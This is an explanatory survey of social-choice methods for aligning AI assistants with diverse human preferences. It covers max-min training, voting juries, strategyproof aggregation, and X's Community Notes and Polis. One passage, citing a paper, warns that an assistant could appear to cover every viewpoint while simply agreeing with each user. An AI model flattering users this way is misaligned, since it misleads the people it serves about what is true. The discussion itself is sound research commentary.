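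A test of the exact method used three simulated types, who wanted long, medium and short text. A reward model trained on pooled answers agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous answers agreed on 93.9%. The suggested approach for real annotators is to fit a separate reward model for each type and average the results. This uses all the data, but it again requires finding the types and estimating their shares.

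Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a developer can lose by working from comparisons alone. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a number β sets how consistently people pick what they prefer. With one comparison per person, for any method there are some populations in which it achieves at most about 2/β of the best possible average utility. If β is 5, people choose a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 99% of the time, and the limit is 39%.

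Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a response, or a random mixture of responses, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any alternative. Ordinary reward training instead uses a pooled reward, which Gölz and colleagues describe as the utility of a "mythical user". Its guarantee is at best about half as good when β is large, and its worst case can be far worse once developers add the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

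### The max-min rule

Chakraborty and colleagues apply the max-min rule to the groups that their method learns. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. It compares an assistant trained on a single pooled reward with one trained only for a particular group, and shows that the group's loss is at least proportional to

ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The minimum loss is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. However, shrinking a group from half the population to almost zero only doubles the minimum loss.

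When groups want opposite things, no single assistant can be ideal for all of them, so the theorem doesn't show that another training rule would remove the loss. Max-min changes how much each group loses, but at the max-min length of 0.55, both camps in the ten-person example are still 0.35 from their ideals.

After fitting a reward model for each group, Chakraborty and colleagues train the assistant in a loop:

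1. Score the assistant's current responses with every group's reward model.
2. Find the group with the lowest average reward.
3. Update the assistant to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
4. Repeat.

In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the test shows that training on a single reward can ignore a minority even when satisfying it would hardly make the majority worse off.

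A larger test used three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each trained assistant's answers beat the original model's. The table shows the results for the group that was in the minority when group sizes differed.

| Training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, other group ten times larger | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
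| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

When the group was heavily outnumbered, training on a single reward made the assistant worse for that group than no training. The other group did about as well under max-min as under a single reward. But max-min was trained on users split evenly between the two groups, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where max-min's advantage is two to eight points. The tests used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

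### Objections to max-min

The max-min result depends heavily on where the analyst places the types. With two reference profiles and squared loss, max-min picks the point halfway between them, so its results match those for equal weighting in the earlier table, from 0.50 to 0.57. Prototypes at 0 and 1 can predict everyone's choices as well as prototypes at 0.2 and 0.9, so we can't tell from the data which pair is right. Applying the rule to people's own profiles would avoid this problem, but errors in estimating those profiles would remain.

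Another objection to max-min is that it can give a tiny group a lot of power. If the earlier population has 500 people at 0.1, 500 at 0.3 and a minority of one at 0.9, minimizing the average loss gives a length of 0.2. Max-min gives 0.5, which raises the average loss about tenfold, from 0.010 to 0.100, to accommodate one person. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which studies how to divide a limited feedback budget between groups, proves that the weights given to groups stop affecting the result as the objective approaches max-min.

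*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a single person with zero welfare reduces a max-min objective to zero, whatever happens to everyone else, so a careless annotator who always picks the longer answer could determine the outcome. Small groups also have the least data, which makes their reward models the least reliable, and max-min training may optimize for the errors in one of those models.

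Supporters can reply that the rule's purpose is to protect people regardless of their numbers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise that maximizes average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. If nobody in the ten-person example may have a loss above 0.16, the length must be between 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.5 gives the lowest average loss in that range. Moving from 0.44 to 0.5 reduces the worst loss from 0.21 to 0.16 and raises the average loss only from 0.098 to 0.102.

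One suggested minimum is that nobody should be worse off than with a model that responds at random. This compares each person's reward with their own reward under the random model, so adding a constant to someone's scores makes no difference, and Shirali and colleagues' objection to max-min doesn't apply.

If only rankings are available, choosing the option that the fewest people rank last is a reasonable substitute for the max-min choice. *Optimal Voting* (2026) proves that, under its model of voters, no rule based on rankings does much better on average for the worst-off person in a large electorate. In the example, three people rank 0.2 last, seven rank 0.9 last and nobody ranks 0.44 last.

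### Adaptive pluralistic alignment

Another approach is to hold an explicit vote each time the assistant responds. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a system with three stages:

1. **Personalized rewards.** The system learns a few basis reward functions and a set of weights for each annotator, as in LoRe. Freedman's version also allows negative weights, so one person can dislike what another likes.
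2. **Democratic filtering.** The assistant generates varied candidate responses. A jury of annotators' reward models ranks them, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the assistant gives the winning response.
3. **Jury adaptation.** As values change, developers ask new people some of the original questions. They keep the basis functions fixed, fit only the new people's weights, and add these people to the pool of jurors.

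Jurors submit rankings, so adding a constant to a juror's scores or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the vote. Using rankings avoids the problems of comparing scores between people, but it discards information about how strongly they feel.

Freedman tested the idea with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basis functions were six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity, and Freedman chose by hand how much people in each century valued them. The fitted reward models' rankings matched the simulated people's true preferences on 86 to 91% of response pairs.

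Juries of 30 then voted on ten responses to each of three questions. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and compared four voting rules. Plurality picks the response with the most first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Copeland's rule picks the response that wins the most head-to-head contests. The fourth rule was the Borda count. The table lists the most frequent winners by response number.

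| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

On two of the three questions, the voting rule determined which century's favorite the mixed jury chose. The 16th-century jurors agreed closely with one another, so most of their first choices probably went to one response, which helped it under plurality and instant runoff. The 20th-century favorite did better under rules that count lower rankings. The 21st-century jurors were a third of the mixed jury, but their favorite was never its most frequent winner. Results also depended on which jurors were randomly drawn. On the marriage question, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41%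 of the mixed juries.

Freedman also bounds how far a jury can fall behind the population when its members were all recruited in the last ω periods. If values move by at most δ per period, using older jurors adds an error of at most (ω − 1)δ / 2. For a window of five periods, the bound is 2δ. A shorter window keeps the jury more current but makes it smaller, and so less representative.

The bound covers only changes that the fixed basis functions can express. If people start to care about something new, fitting new weights won't capture it. Freedman's simulation avoids this problem because all three centuries share the same six concerns. The simulation also gives the system accurate jurors, but in the tests described earlier, LoRe often predicted real newcomers' choices on PRISM no better than a single model. A jury of LoRe's models might therefore not represent its members well. Freedman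 warns that without transparency or public input, a system like this could look democratic while producing unrepresentative results.

### Offering several responses

People don't always need to share one answer. If the assistant offers the ten people both 0.2 and 0.9 and each takes the one they prefer, nine get exactly their ideal length. The average loss is 0.009, compared with 0.098 for the best single length.

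Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that an assistant offering k responses can guarantee that, for any single alternative, a random user will like at least one of the k at least as much with probability

k / (k + 1)

That is 50% for one response, 67% for two and 75% for three, and no method can guarantee more in general. The formula comes from drawing k + 1 responses independently from the same source. Each is equally likely to be the user's favorite, so a particular one beats the other k at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. Cai and Zheng show that there is always a source for which no outside response beats k responses drawn from it more often than this.

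The guarantee also protects minorities above a certain size. If more than 1/(k + 1) of users share a favorite response, the assistant must offer it at least some of the time. With two responses, the group must be more than a third of users, so the three people at 0.9 are too few. With three responses, the threshold falls to a quarter, and the guarantee covers them.

Generating more responses from an ordinary assistant may not help. If everyone always picks the length closer to their ideal, six of the ten people prefer 0.2 to any other length, so Nash learning would produce 0.2 every time, even if asked for ten responses. Cai and Zheng prove that in some populations, extra samples from Nash learning barely improve on its 50% guarantee. They propose training against k copies of the assistant at once, which rewards responses that satisfy people the copies' responses don't. They have not shown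 that this training always converges when k is greater than 1.

How a developer chooses the set still matters. If each person takes the closest response, picking k responses to minimize the total squared loss is the k-means problem, with the responses as centers. Small groups can therefore be poorly served, as they can in k-means. In the earlier population with 29 people at 0.9, neither response in the pair that minimizes the loss suits those 29 people.

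Reading several responses also takes effort. Cai and Zheng suggest that a smaller model could predict which one a user would choose, but that model would need to know the user's preferences, and offering a choice was supposed to make that unnecessary. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects more generally to judging an assistant by a set of responses, because users normally see one response at a time, shaped by what they have already said. An assistant could cover every viewpoint across all its users while simply agreeing with each user.

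Offering a choice works only when people can receive different responses without affecting one another. Ten people can read answers of different lengths, but an online community must make a single decision about whether to remove a post, so its members need a rule for settling disagreements.

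## Honest reports and open disagreement

If people know how a developer will combine their answers, some may gain by misreporting their preferences. Misreporting causes practical problems for collective decisions and makes the record of what people want less accurate.

### Exaggeration under the mean and the median

Suppose the ten people report their ideal lengths and the assistant uses the average, 0.44. The person at 0.5 can raise the average to 0.49 by reporting 1. Everyone else has a similar reason to exaggerate. If all ten do so, the six people at 0.2 report 0, the other four report 1, and the average is 0.40. This is close to the honest average, but the variance of the reports rises from 0.098 to 0.24, and the person at 0.5 appears to have an extreme preference.

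With the median, the person at 0.5 has no reason to lie, because the result is 0.2 whether they report 0.5 or 1. Someone above the median can change it only by reporting a number below it, which would move it further from their ideal. But the median is insensitive to the minority. If the three people at 0.9 all wanted 0.3 instead, the result would still be 0.2.

A developer can give the minority more influence without rewarding exaggeration. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes quantile rules, which rank the reports from lowest to highest and pick the one at a fixed position. With the ten reports here, picking the seventh-lowest gives 0.5 and picking the eighth-lowest gives 0.9. The developer must choose the position before seeing the reports.

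Another option is to add fixed "phantom" reports that belong to nobody and take the median of the enlarged list. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) credits Moulin with analyzing these rules in 1980. With nine phantoms at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the median for the ten people is 0.4. If one of the three people at 0.9 wanted 0.2 instead, the median would be 0.3, so the size of the minority matters. The average is also 0.4 once everyone has exaggerated, but with phantoms people have no reason to lie, so the reports remain a usable record.

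These rules assume that everyone's satisfaction falls steadily on either side of a single ideal. With several dimensions, the usual extension takes the median on each dimension separately. The total distance between people and the result is then never more than about 55% above the minimum. Jia proves that no other strategyproof rule that treats people alike has a better worst-case guarantee on that total.

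The result depends on the choice of axes, however. In the earlier population, 100 people wanted very short, informal answers, 100 wanted very long, informal ones, and ten wanted formal answers of medium length. Separate medians for length and formality give a medium-length answer with a formality of 0. If the axes are instead "length plus formality" and "length minus formality", the medians give a formality of 0.5, although only ten of the 210 people want any formality. The guarantee against lying also requires axes that don't depend on the reports, but a factor model learns its axes from them.

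Separate medians can also be inconsistent when quantities are linked. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Multiplying the first two medians gives a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion.

### Moving the types

Extreme types are especially easy to manipulate because the most extreme people determine where the types are. If the three people at 0.9 report 1, the long type moves to 1, and the person at 0.5 changes from 57% to 62.5% short type even though their report is the same. Even if only one of the three reports 1, the best-fitting types are still 0.2 and 1, and the other two people become 87.5% long type.

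If the developer weights the two types equally, that lie moves the assistant's length from 0.55 to 0.60. Under averaging, it would move the length by only 0.01. The person at 0.5 can get exactly the length they want by pretending to prefer very short answers. Reporting 0.1 moves the short type to 0.1 and the midpoint to 0.5. Weighting the types by people's actual shares removes this extra influence, but the result is then the average of the reports, so people can still gain by exaggerating.

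With clusters, people can also influence which group they join. If the person at 0.5 reports 0.6, k-means puts them with the three people at 0.9 instead of the six at 0.2. Weighting the two centers equally then gives 0.51 instead of 0.57.

Even a personal assistant can give people a reason to exaggerate if it uses shrinkage. In the earlier example, someone whose 20 answers averaged 0.9 got an estimate of 0.82. If their answers averaged 0.99 instead, the estimate would be 0.9.

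Most annotators compare responses instead of reporting numbers, but they can still exaggerate by seeming more certain than they are. With ordinary noise, the pooled reward model in the earlier example ranked a length of 0.44 first. If the six people whose ideal is 0.2 always pick the length closer to it and the others answer as before, 0.2 comes first, winning 66% of its comparisons while 0.44 wins 53%.

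Strategic voting can also hide a minority's preferences. In the Borda count among 0.2, 0.44 and 0.9, the three people at 0.9 can make 0.44 win by ranking it first. They prefer 0.44 to 0.2, but their ballots no longer show that 0.9 is anyone's favorite.

### Strategyproof preference learning

Kleine Buening and colleagues show how a labeler can gain by lying when a method maximizes total reward. In their example, one labeler cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2. Response A has 0.5 of each feature, while response B has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. A has the higher total reward, so the method picks it. If the first labeler pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the method picks B, and that labeler's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A labeler can also gain from a similar lie under max-min training.

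They also prove that preventing such lies can greatly reduce the average reward. If people's rewards can take any form, a fully strategyproof method with k labelers achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. With ten labelers, that is 10%. The proof uses a classic result in voting theory, which says that a strategyproof method must follow a single labeler, choose between two fixed responses, or pick at random among such rules. Such a method will therefore nearly always miss a response that is everybody's close second choice. The median avoids this result on the length scale only because each labeler's preferences have a single peak there.

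The proposed method fits a reward function for each labeler and takes the median of each feature's weight across labelers. It then trains the assistant against the least favorable values consistent with the data. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeler makes more comparisons. This guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the assistant can adjust each feature independently.

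The claim that the method approaches the best average reward as labelers are added has another weakness. It assumes that the median approaches the mean, which may not happen when tastes are skewed. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4, the median is −1 and the mean is 1, however many people take part. The assistant would avoid the feature even though it raises average reward, overriding the minority's strong preference for it.

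A lottery is another way to remove the incentive to lie. For each prompt, the assistant picks a person at random and gives the response that person prefers. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when the lottery picks them. In the ten-person example, the minority at 0.9 gets its ideal 30% of the time. But the average squared loss is 0.197, compared with 0.156 for the median and 0.098 for the mean.

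*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that ordinary reward training is strategyproof, much like this lottery, if labelers always pick the response they prefer and the assistant chooses between responses with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. The result doesn't cover an assistant that always gives the top-scoring response. The paper also finds that the lottery loses almost all achievable welfare in the worst case, but it lost only a limited fraction on four sets of real choices, including Community Alignment.

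### Paying for the truth

Developers could also penalize lying. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers labelers who report how strongly they favor each of two answers. One labeler gives the first answer 60%, and all the others give it 20%. The aggregation rule takes the lowest support any labeler gives each answer and rescales the two numbers to sum to one, which gives the first answer 33%. If the lone labeler instead claims 87% support, the result becomes 60%, which matches their true preference, however many others disagree.

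Their remedy is to charge each labeler for the loss that their report causes to everyone else. For the ten people, with averaging and squared losses, the charge is

9 × (result − average of the other nine reports)²

If the person at 0.5 reports 1, their own loss falls by 0.0035, but their charge rises by 0.0285, so lying leaves them worse off. However, honest people with unusual preferences pay more. Each person at 0.9 pays 0.0235, compared with 0.0064 for each person at 0.2. The method also assumes that developers can charge labelers and that losses can be converted into money. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the charges as taxes, or that AI companies could adjust labelers' pay.

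Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, avoid payments by giving more weight to workers whose past answers were accurate. This works for questions such as whether a road is congested, because sensors can later confirm the answer. Preferences about length or religion can't be checked this way, and judging accuracy by the majority's opinion would reduce the minority's weight.

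For subjective questions, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes such as Bayesian truth serum. This method asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted.

### What a system can report

Honest reports don't help the public much if the published summary hides the disagreement. The table shows how four summaries of the ten people could mislead a reader.

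| Summary | What it says about the ten people | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread | Mean 0.44, standard deviation 0.31 | Most people want a medium length |
| Groups and sizes | 70% around 0.24, 30% at 0.9 | All seven people in the first group agree |
| Extreme types and average shares | 66% short type, 34% long type | 34% of people want long answers |
| Map of positions | Ten points on a line | The positions are exact |

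Readers can mistake a mean and spread for evidence of a consensus that doesn't exist. In a bell-shaped population with this mean and spread, about 37% of people would be within 0.15 of the mean, but only one of the ten people here is. A list of groups can cause the opposite error and suggest divisions that don't exist, as k-means does when it splits a population with a single peak. Extreme types can become caricatures if readers take the reference profiles for descriptions of ordinary members.

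A map requires the fewest assumptions about groups, but it can still distort how much people differ. If each person has given two answers, with the same noise as in the shrinkage example, a map of their raw averages would show about three times the true variance, and a map of the shrunken estimates would show about a third of it. To report the differences honestly, a map therefore has to show how uncertain each position is.

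A summary should also count abstentions. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that most of the answers behind a 50–50 split can reflect no real preference, in which case the split is not a controversy.

Publishing votes is another option. Freedman argues that decisions by a jury of individual reward models are easier to audit because each juror's ranking is available. But the ranking comes from learned basis functions that may have no clear meaning, so an auditor could see how a juror voted without knowing why.

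### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social media platform X, is a large working system that uses a continuous latent model to make public decisions. Contributors write notes that add context to potentially misleading posts, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The core algorithm predicts each rating with a version of the matrix factorization used in recommender systems:

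rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline and iᵤ is how generously rater u rates notes in general. fᵤ is the rater's position on a single hidden dimension, which often resembles a political spectrum, and fₙ is how much the note appeals to one end of it. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's general helpfulness. A recommender would use the whole sum to find notes each person likes, while Community Notes uses iₙ to decide what everyone sees.

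Suppose 80% of raters are on one side, with a factor of 1, and 20% on the other, with a factor of −1. Ratings run from 0 to 1, the baseline is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. If we ignore the penalties the program uses to limit overfitting, the model scores two notes as follows.

| | Larger side's average | Smaller side's average | Overall average | General helpfulness iₙ | Factor fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
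| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 |

Note A has the higher overall average, but only note B passes the threshold. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that X shows a note publicly only if its iₙ is at least 0.4. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds that fₙ must be between −0.5 and 0.5. A note also needs at least five ratings, and the algorithm counts only raters who have rated at least ten notes.

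The system therefore gives the smaller side far more influence than a majority vote would, but only on the main dimension. Suppose a note misrepresents a group that makes up a tenth of each side. The group rates the note 0 and everyone else rates it 0.8. Both sides then average 0.72, iₙ is 0.52, and the note appears, because the one-dimensional model treats the group's objection as noise. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) says that the algorithm uses only one dimension to avoid overfitting.

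### What changed after X adopted the algorithm

X switched to this algorithm on February 28, 2022. Before that, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the change.

Contributors' estimated positions became less clearly divided into two camps, even among people who were active in both periods. In a separate analysis of who rated whom positively or negatively, a score for how neatly contributors split into opposing groups also fell, from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so people disagreed more often but divided less consistently along the same lines. Other changes on the platform could explain some of this, since X didn't assign the algorithm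 to contributors at random.

The evidence that the notes themselves improved is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes. Those written after the change scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Requiring agreement across sides also leaves many posts without a visible note. Only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, and it appears on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. If the number still to come keeps halving every six hours, about 95% of reposts have happened by hour 26. Bertani and colleagues cite evidence that the most polarizing posts are less likely to get a note that both sides accept.

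### Manipulation and disclosure on X

Raters can manipulate this system too. In the example, note B's iₙ falls below 0.4 if 29% of the smaller side, only about 6% of all raters, rate it 0 despite finding it helpful. Members of the larger side could also pose as members of the smaller side through their ratings of other notes. If they made up 23% of that side, their top ratings could get note A published.

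*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports simulations that run the open-source algorithm with biased and manipulative raters. The algorithm removes raters who consistently disagree with the final decisions. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists further defenses in the live system, including a check for groups of people who rate notes together. But a filter based on agreement may also remove honest people with unusual views.

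The rules for new contributors create a similar problem. Newcomers must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus, so they have a reason to predict that consensus instead of saying what they think. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the rise in negative ratings, because pointing out a flaw takes less work than checking a note's sources.

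Community Notes is unusually open to researchers. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the published algorithm and reproduced 99.7% of the notes' statuses. But ordinary readers don't see a note that fails because the two sides disagree about it, even though the algorithm has estimated both its general helpfulness and its appeal to each side. As of November 2026, Meta was introducing its own version of the system, so choices about what to show readers will affect many more people.

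### Polis

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, shows more of the disagreement. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software uses principal component analysis to place voters on a two-dimensional map and k-means to divide them into opinion groups. It then shows how each group voted, including which statements set a group apart and which have support in every group.

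If notes A and B were statements in Polis, readers could see that one divides the groups and the other unites them. The option to pass also helps separate opposition from indifference. But the groups come from k-means, which has the weaknesses described earlier, so organizers should publish the votes on individual statements along with the map. Readers can then check whether the groups really disagree.
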